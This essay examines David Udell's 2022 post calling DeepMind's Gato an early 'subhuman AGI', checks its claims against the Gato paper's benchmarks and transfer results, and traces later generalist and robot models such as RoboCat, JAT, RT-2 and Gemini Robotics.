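# David Udell's 2022 post "Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI"

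## What Gato was and what DeepMind's paper measured

In May 2022 David Udell published *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI* on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk. Udell wrote the post in a hurry at a workshop on forecasting AI. Udell argued that Gato, a system the AI laboratory DeepMind had announced two days before, was already a "subhuman AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as a person. Udell used "subhuman AGI" to mean an AI that does many disparate tasks only modestly worse than a typical human. Udell also reported shorter timelines (estimates of the time until AGI exists) than before.

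Gato is a single neural network that uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat, move simulated bodies and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Other systems could already do these things separately, often better. How much evidence of generality the combination provides depends on how DeepMind counted the tasks and what it compared Gato with.

### How Gato worked

Gato is a transformer, the neural network design behind large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-3. A transformer reads a sequence of units called tokens and predicts the next one. In an LLM, the tokens are pieces of text. For Gato, DeepMind's researchers also turned everything else a task involves into tokens, then trained the network much like an LLM.

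Text becomes whole numbers below 32,000, each standing for a fragment of a word. An image becomes a grid of square patches, read row by row. A sensor reading, such as the angle of a robot's joint, takes a little more work because it can be any number at all. The researchers first squashed it with the function

$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(100\,|x| + 1)}{\log(100 \cdot 256 + 1)}$$

which sends a reading of 1 to about 0.45 and a reading of 256 to exactly 1, so that nearly half of the output range goes to readings between −1 and 1. They clipped the result to that same range, cut the range into 1,024 equal bins, and numbered the bins from 32,000 upwards to keep them clear of the text tokens. Continuous actions, like the speed of a robot arm, already lay between −1 and 1 and went straight into the bins. Each moment of a task then reads as a run of observation tokens, a separator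 and a run of action tokens, with the next moment following on.

During training, the network predicted each token from the ones before it, but only its predictions of text and actions counted towards the training error. So in a game, Gato had to learn which button the player in the recording pressed, but not what the next screen would look like.

That player was usually another program. For most tasks, DeepMind first trained a specialist by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error towards a reward, and recorded what it did. The paper calls the recorded players "experts", though few were human and some had not learned anything. In BabyAI, a set of grid-world puzzles with written instructions, the expert was a hand-written bot with access to information that an ordinary player lacks. DeepMind kept only the episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's return (its total reward).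 Gato itself did no trial and error. Most of its training was distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of others that are already trained.

Gato used one network for hundreds of tasks, and it needed a way to tell them apart because two tasks could share the same robot and camera view. DeepMind therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with a stretch of recorded play from the same task. At test time, a successful demonstration showed Gato which task to perform. DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes how the demonstration goes in as tokens, followed by the first observation. Gato then produces an action one token at a time, the environment responds with a new observation, and the cycle repeats. All of this had to fit in a context window of 1,024 tokens, the most the model could take into account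 at once.

DeepMind trained Gato for 1 million steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of roughly 524 billion tokens. Control tasks, where the output is an action, had 85.3% of the sampling weight. The main text dataset had 6.7%, or about 35 billion tokens, and images paired with text made up the rest. The paper's figures for dataset size and sampling weight imply that, within the control data, training covered the main set of Atari recordings about forty times but only some 2% of the largest set of simulated-body recordings.

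With 1.18 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), Gato was small even for 2022; Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion. DeepMind kept it small because the robot arm needs a new command twenty times a second, and a bigger network could not have produced commands in time on the graphics card beside the arm. Even so, on the real robot DeepMind had to cut the context to a single step and have the network produce all parts of an action at once, and each command still took about a hundredth of a second too long. DeepMind expected better hardware to allow bigger networks.

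### What "450 out of 604" counts

The result that caught Udell's eye is that Gato scored above 50% of the expert score on over 450 of 604 tasks. The scale runs from a policy that acts at random, at 0%, to the specialist, at 100%:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{Gato's return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random return}}$$

Gato's return is the average of 50 attempts, and the expert's is the best average it sustained over a long run of recorded episodes. A score of 50% puts Gato halfway between random actions and the expert, which is a specialist program. The scale doesn't include human performance, and the expert might be far better or far worse than a person.

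The 604 is also a strange denominator, because it adds 8 datasets of text or images to the 596 control tasks. The datasets have no expert and no return, so Gato cannot reach 50% of an expert's score on them, and leaving them out slightly improves its result. A bigger problem is that three families supply 402 of the control tasks, about two thirds. DM Lab, a first-person 3D world for testing navigation and memory, supplies 254. Another 110 come from the DeepMind Control Suite of simulated bodies, which appears in four versions: with direct readings of the body's state, with camera images, and with small and large random changes to the physics. The other 38 use three simulated bodies with different limbs missing.

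The DM Lab expert was also a weak standard of comparison. DeepMind trained a single agent on 18 levels, then ran it without further training on all 255 levels from which Gato's 254 came. On most levels, matching the expert therefore meant matching an agent that had never trained on that level.

Gato's results were decent but uneven across task families. It passed 80% of the expert score on nearly every BabyAI level. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it passed 50% on 44 of 45 tasks but 90% on only 3. On the basic version of the Control Suite, it passed 50% on 21 of 30 tasks.

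The paper's only large comparison with people used Atari games. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 of the 51 games in the main set, and more than doubled it on 11. DeepMind also trained a model of the same size on Atari alone, which reached human level on 44. Some of the gap may be due to how little of Gato's training was on Atari, but judging by these scores, the other 500-odd tasks didn't help Gato play the games and probably made it worse at them.

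The paper reports no scores for language. It includes sample captions, which the researchers did not cherry-pick, and a few cherry-picked conversations. The researchers concede that Gato's replies are often superficial or factually wrong.

DeepMind also tested whether larger models perform better, using versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the expert percentages within each family of tasks and then across families, so that DM Lab would not dominate the result. With the same amount of training data, the larger model did better each time. The comparison covered only three sizes and only tasks that the models had trained on.

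### Did one task help with another?

A network that had merely stored 600 separate skills could get all of the scores above. Transfer would be evidence of something more. Transfer is how training on one task affects performance on another, and it is positive if the training helps and negative if it harms.

DeepMind kept four tasks out of training to test for this. The researchers had hoped Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, but its 1,024-token context was too short to hold enough of one. Instead, they fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small number of demonstrations of the new task. They used the 364-million-parameter version to save computing power and compared four starting points: a model trained on the full training set, one trained only on the new task's family, one trained only on text and images, and one with random weights.

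| Held-out task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (Control Suite) | Training on everything did best, the same family alone came second; text and images gave no benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm (Meta-World) | Same order, smaller gap; text and images did harm |
| Foraging for apples (DM Lab) | The same family alone nearly reached the maximum score, and adding everything else gave no visible gain; text and images helped |
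| Boxing (Atari) | Random weights beat every kind of pretraining |

The cart-pole result is the paper's best evidence for a generalist, since data from unrelated families did improve the outcome. The researchers plausibly suggest that training on photographs helped with the apple task because DM Lab's images look fairly natural. The boxing result is awkward for the generalist case, because a network pretrained on dozens of Atari games learned boxing less well than a network with no pretraining. DeepMind guesses that the game's images look too different from the rest of the data. The scores in all four comparisons are also generous, because the researchers tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and reported its best smoothed score.

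### Stacking blocks

The robot experiments mattered most to Udell, who took them as a sign of AI reaching into the physical world. They use a benchmark from *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021), in which a robot arm has 20 seconds to stack a red block on a blue one with a green one in the way. The blocks have slanted sides, many faces or awkward proportions, so some need balancing and some will roll. The harder version tests the robot on five sets of shapes that were not in its training.

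Gato succeeded 50.2% of the time on the unseen shapes. The baseline that DeepMind chose for comparison got 49%. With 1,000 attempts behind Gato's figure, a gap that small is well within chance, and Lee and colleagues had reported other results on the same test:

| Agent | How it worked | Success, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| CRR-IMP | Imitated recorded real attempts, giving more weight to the actions it judged better | 55.6% |
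| Sim-to-real agent | Learned in simulation, then ran on the real arm unchanged | 51.9% |
| Scripted agent | Programmed by hand and tuned on the test shapes | 51.2% |
| Gato | Imitated the successful attempts of a sim-to-real agent, among hundreds of other tasks | 50.2% |
| BC-IMP (DeepMind's chosen baseline) | Imitated successful real attempts only | 49.0% |

The baseline also learned from a weaker agent, an early one that scored 32.6% on the test shapes, whereas Gato's stacking data came, according to DeepMind, from the best agent of the 2021 work. It is fair to say that Gato stacked about as well as a good single-purpose system while also being able to do many other things. For a human comparison, Lee and colleagues hired four outsiders to do the task in simulation with a game pad, who succeeded 46.6% of the time, mostly because stacking blocks with a game pad is hard.

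DeepMind then fine-tuned Gato on recordings of the robot stacking the test shapes. Gato matched the "expert" with 10 episodes and beat it with 100 or 1,000, though its performance dropped a little at 5,000. Udell called this a crucial data point and read it as Gato catching up with the best RL systems. But the expert was an agent that had never trained on the test shapes. The experiment follows the set-up of *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2022), which calls this kind of agent a "suboptimal" teacher and reports that it succeeded on the real robot between 36.6% and 88.4% of the time depending on the shapes, about 58% on average. In the same paper, an agent trained on 35,000 episodes with the test shapes averaged about 70%. Gato's speed is still impressive, since a robot needs nearly a day for 1,000 episodes but only about a quarter of an hour for 10.

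DeepMind also tested Gato on a new robot stacking task. All of Gato's stacking data showed red objects being placed on blue ones, while the new task was to place blue on green, using shapes that Gato had not trained on. A person steered the arm through 500 demonstrations with a 3D mouse, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and the researchers fine-tuned Gato on these plus some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded in one of 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

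Pretraining clearly made the difference there, but the comparison doesn't show which part of it mattered. Gato had already trained on about 387,000 simulated stacking episodes and 15,000 real ones, while the other network started from scratch. Testing a model trained only on stacking would have settled the question, and DeepMind did this in simulation, for red on blue, with the 364-million-parameter version. The stacking-only model did best overall. After one episode of fine-tuning it matched the agent that had learned from 35,000, and with more fine-tuning it did better. Even a model trained only on the Control Suite's simulated bodies beat the model trained on the full mixture in two conditions, with no fine-tuning and with a lot of it.

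These results are in an appendix chart, which commenters in 2022 cited as Figure 17 and which is Figure 19 in the paper's final version. Critics of Udell's post relied heavily on it. DeepMind interpreted the results to mean that Gato, at its current size, could give up some of its breadth to learn a new robot task from fewer examples.

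## Udell's argument and the objections to it

DeepMind announced Gato on Thursday 12 May 2022. Udell described the news as two days old, so he wrote the post on Saturday 14 May. EA UCLA, the effective altruism group at the University of California, Los Angeles, was holding a weekend retreat on AI timelines and had set aside most of Saturday for writing forecasts.

According to Lenny McCline, one of the organisers, the retreat had 12 participants, about three quarters of them undergraduates. Most already planned to work on AI safety. The organisers wanted each person to form an "inside view", meaning a forecast based on their own analysis of current systems rather than the opinions of senior researchers. One of the set questions was how Gato should change a person's sense of urgency. Most participants forecast AGI in under 15 years, largely because of Gato. McCline wished afterwards that some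 more sceptical machine-learning experts had come.

Udell opens the post by warning that it is a first attempt at a timelines model without deferring to anyone, that it rests on few data points, and that it deliberately overreaches as an exercise. He started from a short exchange on LessWrong, in a thread about DeepMind's paper. A user called Yitz had quoted the "450 out of 604" result and asked whether it would be fair to call Gato AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered, "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI."

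### The argument in six steps

1. A subhuman AGI is only modestly worse than a typical human across many tasks. Udell admitted in a footnote that this stretches the term, since "AGI" usually implies human-level ability.
2. Gato meets the definition, if other AI models set the bar for good but subhuman performance.
3. Gato adapts to tasks that DeepMind held out of its training, including tasks on a real robot, after 10 episodes of fine-tuning.
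4. Gato is small, and DeepMind hardly optimised it. It is more or less a language model put to work on other things, so successors that someone has designed for the purpose should do much better.
5. Gato's success tells every laboratory that the recipe works. More of them will race towards AGI for profit, and it will be harder for them to coordinate on safety.
6. If subhuman AGI is here and the final race is beginning, then timelines are "extraordinarily short".

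Udell's conclusion depends on two conditions and gives no date. He reported being scared and having shortened his timelines, but did not give his earlier or revised estimates.

Udell qualified the claim, expecting Gato to share GPT-3's erratic competence because the two models have much the same architecture. The post quotes the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who had read tens of thousands of language model samples and found no stable set of skills in the models. A model would get a fact right, then wrong, then right again, and would sometimes make mistakes that no person would make. Udell thought Gato brought the same mix of competence and failure into the physical world, and that a decade of further work would remove many of the failures.

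This limit doesn't fit the definition well. "Modestly worse than a typical human" suggests a slightly clumsy person, but a system can have the same average score as that person and fail in much stranger ways. DeepMind's average scores don't distinguish between the two.

### Checking the steps against the paper

The definition compares an AI with a typical human, but Udell's verdict on Gato compares it with other AI models. Udell did say openly that he had changed the standard. The paper has little data for judging Gato by the human standard, because DeepMind made only one large comparison with people, on Atari games. Nobody had measured whether Gato was modestly or drastically worse than a person at most of its tasks. One commenter under the post wrote that Gato had solved more than 100 tasks at full human performance, but the paper does not report this.

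People also disagreed about whether performance is the right test. In the thread where Kokotajlo made the original remark, one commenter objected that Gato could not plan, meaning that it could not simulate the results of different actions and use that to do better at a task. The commenter contrasted it with Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Others replied that a network might learn to plan just by predicting the moves of good players, and that it could learn something from its context without its weights changing. Gato's training did include Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which some mistakes can't be undone. But the recordings it learned from came from an agent that had already learned the puzzle, and a good score wouldn't show whether Gato was planning or recalling similar positions. Several people in the thread settled on calling Gato "proto-AGI".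 If AGI means the ability to pick up new kinds of task, as LessWrong's glossary entry suggests, the number of tasks Gato was trained on is weak evidence of it.

The evidence on new tasks therefore matters, and Udell read too much into the 10 episodes, which covered new block shapes in a stacking task that Gato already knew. The closest thing to a new robot task in the paper, stacking a blue block on a green one, took 500 human demonstrations as well as simulated ones.

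Udell, like DeepMind, attributed Gato's need for fine-tuning to its short context window. A longer window had not been tested, so learning from a demonstration in the prompt was still only a hope.

Udell was right that Gato was small for a language model, but it was not small for a program that plays games or moves simulated bodies. A member of DeepMind's safety team commented on LessWrong that a tenth of the network could be used for each domain, and that 100 million parameters are more than enough to perform well in domains like these, which would make it unsurprising that one network could handle them all.

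The part of Udell's argument about a race depends on how much Gato revealed that wasn't already known. Jack Clark (2022), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, read Gato similarly in his newsletter, calling it "The dawn of really preliminary, general AI systems". But Clark presented Gato as the latest case of a familiar pattern, in which the crudest approach works surprisingly well when scaled up. GPT-3 had already demonstrated this for text. Adept, a start-up that planned to train large transformers to operate software, had already raised money from investors. Gato may have encouraged such companies, but they had good reasons to try this approach before it appeared.

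### A cloud folder full of models

The most thorough objection under Udell's post came from a machine-learning researcher who had been "thoroughly underwhelmed" by Gato. The critic said that DeepMind had clearly distilled many trained policies (programs that choose actions) into one network, but that Gato did nothing beyond this. As far as the paper showed, the critic argued, Gato was no more of a generalist than a cloud storage folder containing all the original models and a script to pick which one to run. Adding text to the training data was like uploading a poor language model to the same folder, where it would not interact with the other models.

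The critic also corrected Udell about the robot "expert", which was only a baseline that the fine-tuned models were supposed to beat. Lee and colleagues had already transferred models to a real robot and fine-tuned them on recorded data, using the same blocks. The critic was right on these points, and they remove most of the support for what Udell had called a crucial data point.

The folder comparison is harder to assess. Kokotajlo agreed that Gato was about what past progress implied, but argued that a single network matters because transfer should appear as models grow and train for longer on more tasks. A folder of separate models can't improve in that way. The critic accepted that this might happen but asked why anyone would take such an indirect route, since training a Gato requires first training the policies that generate its data. Given a new task, one could instead take the closest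 of those policies and use all the compute to fine-tune it. That policy would usually be much smaller than Gato, so training it further would take less compute. The critic thought DeepMind should have compared Gato with this approach.

Kokotajlo and another commenter replied that the original policies may not exist or may not be usable. For example, people could fly drones through a warehouse for a while, and a network could train on the recordings. Other data might come from a search program that is too slow to run in practice, from agents whose owners have since deleted them, or from a program that relies on information available only in a simulator. The BabyAI bot, which generated some of Gato's training data, could not be run in Gato's place because it relied on extra information. The agent that generated some of Gato's simulated robot-arm data had learned from human demonstrations.

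The reply shows that the method could be useful where a folder of models is impossible. It is a weaker defense of Gato itself, because DeepMind had trained most of the specialists for Gato's control tasks and could have fine-tuned them directly. The critic made a similar point, that everyone was talking about the control results and the data for those came overwhelmingly from trained policies.

The commenter who listed the missing policies also disputed the idea that an imitator can't beat its teachers. A network trained on recordings of a player who makes occasional mistakes can learn the player's skill without the mistakes. It can also combine one teacher's strong opening with another's strong endgame, or train only on the better attempts. This is true, and Gato did beat its expert on some tasks. But an expert's score is sometimes a weak standard, as in DM Lab.

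#### How broad should the training be?

The critic then argued that fine-tuning any model is a way of gaining from transfer, and that related tasks transfer best. One can pretrain a network on a single closely related task, on a group of similar tasks, or, as with Gato, on everything. The critic expected that, for a fixed amount of computing power, a mixture between these extremes would work best, because unrelated data takes the place of related data.

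DeepMind's results support this less clearly than the critic suggested. The critic called the transfer results "mostly or entirely negative", which is too harsh, since training on everything worked best on two of the four held-out tasks, though not in the simulated stacking experiment.

Other readers reached a more favourable conclusion by using an easier comparison. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shared the critic's lack of interest in one big network doing the work of 600 small ones. But it found the held-out tasks fascinating, because the fine-tuned Gato beat a model trained specifically for the task on three of the four. That model started from random weights, so beating it shows that pretraining helps, which people already knew. To show that the breadth of its pretraining helps, Gato has to beat a model that was pretrained more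 narrowly.

Kokotajlo's prediction that transfer would come with scale was also untested. DeepMind compared the broad and narrow mixtures at only one model size, so its results can't show whether unrelated data becomes more useful as a network grows.

The DeepMind safety researcher also suggested that transfer was weak because games and simulators are too uniform. If every training example comes from the same few pieces of code, a network can rely on shortcuts that work only there. Photographs of the real world vary in so many connected ways that the network has to learn features that are useful elsewhere. If this is right, the boxing result is evidence about Atari more than about generalist training, and adding more simulated tasks of the same sort wouldn't help much.

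By the end, Kokotajlo thought the two sides were partly talking past each other, and this seems right. The critic wanted to know whether a practitioner would ever have a reason to use Gato, while Kokotajlo wanted to know what it implied about future systems. A method can be useless today and still be an early version of something important. The DeepMind safety researcher suggested testing whether the combined system can do something that none of the separate ones could, which bears on both questions. For example, it would be a new ability if a person could draw an arrow on a picture and a robot would then move the object that way, but Gato showed nothing of the kind.

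### Sourbut's critique

In *Gato's Generalisation* (2022), Oliver Sourbut reached much the same conclusion as the critic, who cited the post and largely agreed with it. Sourbut was playing devil's advocate. He expected big advances in general-purpose agents within two decades, but didn't think Gato was a step towards them.

To judge whether Gato was impressively compact, Sourbut compared it with DQN, a DeepMind system that had learned Atari games from the screen years earlier, by trial and error and without demonstrations. The first version of DQN had under a million parameters and the later one slightly over a million, about a thousandth as many as Gato. DQN chose each move using only the last four frames, while Gato could take in perhaps 50. The later version also needed only a quarter as much play per game as the Atari experts that Gato copied.

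DQN needed a separate network for each game, so Gato should be compared with a collection of such networks. One network the size of the later DQN for each of Gato's 596 control tasks would total roughly 750 million parameters, about two thirds of Gato's count. Some tasks would need a bigger network, and Gato also handles text and images. Still, by this estimate, the cloud folder might not need to be larger than Gato, and it would take far less compute to run because only one small model would be working at a time.

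Text, images and actions enter the network in recognisably different forms, and each family of tasks arranges them differently. Sourbut also suspected that Gato learns to use these differences to identify the task internally early on, then handles each task more or less separately. The tasks would mostly share the early processing, such as turning image patches into useful features. That would explain why related tasks help each other and distant ones don't. Sourbut doubted that there was any general core of strategy or planning for the tasks to share.

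Any remaining benefit of pretraining might come from what Sourbut called "burn in". Random starting weights are hard to train, and some training on almost anything moves them into a better range. The boxing result counts against this as a general explanation, because the model that started from random weights did best there.

Sourbut labelled all of this as speculation and listed experiments that could test it:

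- Hold out many more tasks than four, including more than one Atari game and some that are unlike anything in the training data. Success on the unfamiliar ones would have changed Sourbut's mind substantially.
- Compare Gato with the specialists it copied on parameter count and on computing power per step. A good result would make Gato a valuable distillation method, which Sourbut thought would be a more accurate way to present it.
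- Leave images out of the pretraining, to see whether they account for the benefit that text and images seemed to bring on some tasks.
- Try to identify the current task from the activity in the network's early layers, using a very simple classifier.

The last experiment would be easy to run but not decisive, because any network that does hundreds of tasks has to identify the current one, whether or not it then uses shared skills. A better test of whether the network handles tasks separately would be to disable the parts most active in one task and see whether performance on the others drops.

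### "Already priced in"

Some of the people who took AGI most seriously were unmoved by Gato. Kokotajlo, whose remark had prompted Udell's post, wrote that the result was "already priced in" and that most people in AI safety would have predicted it, though he was a little surprised that such a small model worked so well. He thought people were right to be alarmed about AGI but should have been alarmed earlier, and he compared them to those who ignored COVID until the hospitals filled up.

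The DeepMind safety researcher was no more surprised. This researcher already believed that the algorithms of 2020 could produce AI that would transform the world, given huge computing power, suitable data and some engineering, and put the median date at around 2045. So someone could be unsurprised by Gato without having very short timelines.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and prominent advocate of scaling, was shocked anyway. Less than four years before, training one network on several Atari games tended to make it worse at each of them, and researchers needed careful engineering to get even mediocre results across the set. DeepMind had now trained one network on hundreds of tasks with no special measures, and it learned them. Gwern wrote that earlier work on transformers had made this result expected, but that nobody had demonstrated it with so many tasks. This is a fair account of what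 was new, although Gato's Atari scores suggest that sharing a network still hurt performance.

Whether Gato should shorten a person's timelines depends on what that person expected beforehand. Udell admitted that he barely had a model of AI progress before reading the paper, and a large change of mind is reasonable for someone in that position. Gato is weaker evidence for anyone who had followed the earlier work. Forecasters in general also seemed to shorten their timelines. After the announcement, the estimate for AGI on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions from the public, was 2035, about a decade earlier than before. However, the language model PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2 had come out the previous month and may account for part of the change.

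## The larger Gato that was expected and what was built instead

Udell expected purpose-built successors to do much better than Gato, and senior people at DeepMind talked as though they were coming. On 14 May 2022, the day Udell wrote the post, Nando de Freitas, a senior author of the Gato paper, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was replying to an opinion column in The Next Web, a technology news site, that had compared Gato to a games console with 600 games stored on it. In the rest of the thread, de Freitas wanted bigger models, but also safer and more efficient ones, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". That covers so much of AI research that it is hard to say what would have proved the claim wrong.

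That summer, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Gato could be scaled up "massively more" and that "we're in the middle of doing that".

On LessWrong, someone asked what Gato could do if it were 10, 100 or 1,000 times bigger, with data to match. One commenter was 95% confident that nobody would build the 100-times version, and 99.9% confident about the 1,000-times version, because the training data would be too difficult to produce. Most of Gato's data came from specialist agents that somebody had to train first, so DeepMind would have to find another way to get training data. The same commenter gave even odds that a 1,000-times Gato, if it existed, could handle or quickly learn almost any problem on the scale of its training tasks.

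Later in 2022, participants in a LessWrong thread called *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* made forecasts for a "Gato II". Kokotajlo suggested asking specific questions, then made up some numbers to start the discussion. Another participant gave forecasts for a version that might appear within four months.

| Question about Gato II | Kokotajlo | Another participant |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5 to 50 billion (75%) | 50 to 200 billion (80%) |
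| Context window | 2 to 4 times as long | 2 to 4 times as long |
| No major new algorithms | 75% | 50% |
| Some visible transfer between tasks | 70% | 75% |
| Still worse than humans at Atari games it hadn't trained on | 90% | 80% |

DeepMind does not appear to have published a larger Gato, so most of these forecasts can't be scored. The 95% forecast has held up, and so has the reason behind it, because the systems that followed got most of their knowledge from other data.

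The DeepMind safety researcher who was unsurprised by Gato had a different objection, which was that separate networks that each did their own job and used the others as tools would be far more useful economically. A commenter asked whether it wasn't worrying to imagine a robot controller with the broad knowledge of Flamingo, a DeepMind model that answers questions about images. The researcher agreed that this would happen eventually. With enough data, computing power and model capacity, one network trained end to end would beat a system of parts. But harder tasks would need more of all three, so at any given time systems of parts would handle the hardest tasks.

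### RoboCat and an open imitation

DeepMind's most direct follow-up to Gato, *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), was narrower and no bigger. It kept Gato's transformer design and 1.18 billion parameters but was trained only on robot arms lifting, stacking and inserting things. RoboCat learned 240 tasks this way, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 13 more.

RoboCat's task is specified by a picture of the finished result, such as an apple in a bowl. The last frame of any recording can serve as this picture because it shows a result the robot did reach, so even failed attempts can be used for training. The researchers also trained the network to predict the camera image five steps ahead, whereas Gato had predicted only actions and text. The context window stayed at 1,024 tokens, or about three moments of a task.

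RoboCat also made some of its own data. A person steered the arm through 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the network on them. The copy then practised on a real robot, and recordings of this practice went into the training set for the next RoboCat. This partly addresses the supply problem, although each new skill still required human demonstrations to start, and the researchers demonstrated only one round.

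On the blue-on-green stacking task, a version of RoboCat trained on a limited set of tasks reached 88% after 500 demonstrations, against Gato's 60%. The comparison is a little unfair to Gato, which had not trained with those blocks before. On the easier version of the stacking benchmark, where the shapes are familiar, RoboCat averaged 80%, Gato 78% and single-purpose agents 79%. RoboCat could do many more things with a robot than Gato, but it was hardly better at this benchmark, which they shared. It also failed at some tasks, fitting wooden shapes into matching holes only 13% of the time after 1,000 demonstrations.

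On transfer, Bousmalis and colleagues compared the limited version with the full RoboCat, which was the same size but had trained on more tasks. The full version did better even on the tasks that both had trained on, whereas in Gato's simulated stacking experiment the narrow model had done better. All of RoboCat's extra data, unlike Gato's, came from robot arms, some of them doing very similar tasks.

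A RoboCat with 364 million parameters was worse at building towers in simulation than networks trained only for that task, but the full-sized RoboCat beat them. This lends some support to Kokotajlo's argument that the benefits of sharing a network across tasks would appear as networks grew.

The other close relative, JAT, came from outside DeepMind. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) built it at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an open version of the idea, and released the data and the expert agents along with it. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* describes the model, which is less than a sixth of Gato's size and trained for about nine days on eight graphics cards. JAT packs each observation, whatever its size, into one unit of the sequence, so its context covers 19 times as many moments of an Atari game as Gato's.

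JAT roughly tied with Gato on Atari (31.1% of the expert score against 30.9%) but scored well below it on the simulated arm tasks of Meta-World (62.8% against 87.0%). The researchers warn against relying on these comparisons, because their experts differed from Gato's and they had to estimate the random-agent scores. JAT's language was very poor. For example, it completed "My favorite book is" with "a book by the author of the book."

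In a smaller experiment on six tasks, Gallouédec and colleagues found that predicting observations as well as actions raised the average score from 94.5% to 99.1% when observation prediction carried very little weight in training, but that too much weight hurt performance. Gato's designers had left observation prediction out, and RoboCat's results also suggest that it would have been useful.

### Adding actions to a model that already handles text and images

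Gato and JAT started from random weights and learned mostly from recorded control data. Robotics researchers soon began instead with large models that companies had already trained on text and images from the web, then taught them to move robots.

There were two ways to do this. Google's PaLM-E (2023) wrote instructions in ordinary language, such as which bag to pick up, and separate controllers carried them out. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2023, produced the movements itself. Its designers wrote each arm movement as a short string of numbers, so the network could handle actions as text, and trained it on robot recordings and web data together. They called the result a vision-language-action model, a term still in use. Gato had also turned actions into tokens, but RT-2's network had learned much more before it was trained on robot data.

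In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor RT-1, which had learned mainly from robot data. RT-2 was also vastly larger, so that gap alone doesn't show that pretraining helped. A better comparison used a 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2. It did very badly when trained from scratch on robot data. It did several times better when it started from web pretraining, and a 55-billion-parameter version did better still.

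Later in 2023, Google DeepMind and a large group of university laboratories pooled their recordings as Open X-Embodiment, with data from 22 kinds of robot. A small model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. This advantage was limited to laboratories with little data. When a laboratory had plenty, only the 55-billion-parameter model benefited from other laboratories' recordings. That model also succeeded about three times as often as the original RT-2 on skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings.

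The start-up Physical Intelligence tested how much each source of data contributes to its household robot model π0.5 (2025). In the first stage of training, over 97% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework. When the researchers left out the data from other kinds of robot, the model did clearly worse at chores. Leaving out the web data made little difference to the chores overall, but it made the robot worse at following instructions about unfamiliar objects. Web data seems to help a robot understand what a person is asking for, and data from other robots seems to help it with the movements.

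Google DeepMind's current robots continue this line of work. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Gemini Robotics 1.5 as a model that learns across different robot bodies and reasons in words before it moves. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that a smaller version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Gato needed more examples than that just to stack different colours on a robot it had already been trained on. However, Parada's announcement gives no success rates for the new robots, so "adapt" could cover a range of results.

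The newest version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out on 10 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the company's figures, it succeeded 30% to 100% more often than an earlier baseline, depending on the kind of task, across more than 200 real tasks that included tying bows and transferring liquids. It was also 20% to 30% faster. These gains are large, but a comparison of two finished products can't show how much came from pretraining and how much from more or better robot data.

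### Who was right about transfer

The 2022 critics said that Gato was no better than a folder of separate models. RT-2 is good evidence against the general claim that combining tasks in one model adds nothing. The DeepMind safety researcher had suggested looking for an ability that none of the separate systems would have, and RT-2 had some. When asked for something to hammer a nail with, a version of RT-2 that wrote a short plan before acting picked up a rock. It hadn't learned to do that from any robot recording, and a language model with no arm couldn't have picked up the rock.

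Kokotajlo's prediction that transfer would arrive with scale has also held up well. In both RoboCat and Open X-Embodiment, the larger network benefited from a mixture of training data that did little for the smaller one or harmed it. DeepMind had compared broad and narrow training for Gato using a model with only 364 million parameters, and the 2023 results suggest that this was too small to show whether broad training helps.

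But the critic who made the folder comparison was right to expect related data to help most. Nobody in this line of work kept adding Atari recordings to robot training data in the hope that they would help. RoboCat's designers dropped the games, except for some images they used to train the part of the model that processes pictures. Later teams chose web data for what it could teach about objects and instructions. Gallouédec and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no work demonstrating transfer across domains in generalist agents. That seems too strong given RT-2, which they cite, but it is fair for agents built like Gato. There is also much less evidence that learning to control robots makes a model better at language than that learning language makes it better at controlling robots.

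Training on games eventually produced positive transfer as well, once the games were varied enough. SIMA, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, plays commercial 3D video games from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse, following plain-language instructions such as "climb the ladder". Agents trained on several games did better than agents trained on one. An agent trained without a particular game did nearly as well on it, on average, as one trained only on that game. SIMA 2 (2025), built around a Gemini model, did much better than SIMA on games that neither had trained on. These results fit the safety researcher's view that earlier networks got worse when trained on several Atari games at once because those games are not varied enough. They also suggest that the 90% forecast about unfamiliar games depended heavily on keeping Gato's method.

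### Agents that act through text

Meanwhile, LLMs became general agents without controlling robot arms or joysticks. An LLM writes a command, such as a web search or a few lines of code. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the result to the model's context, which the model reads before writing the next command. Gato used the same loop, in which each action is followed by a new observation, but in this case both are text.

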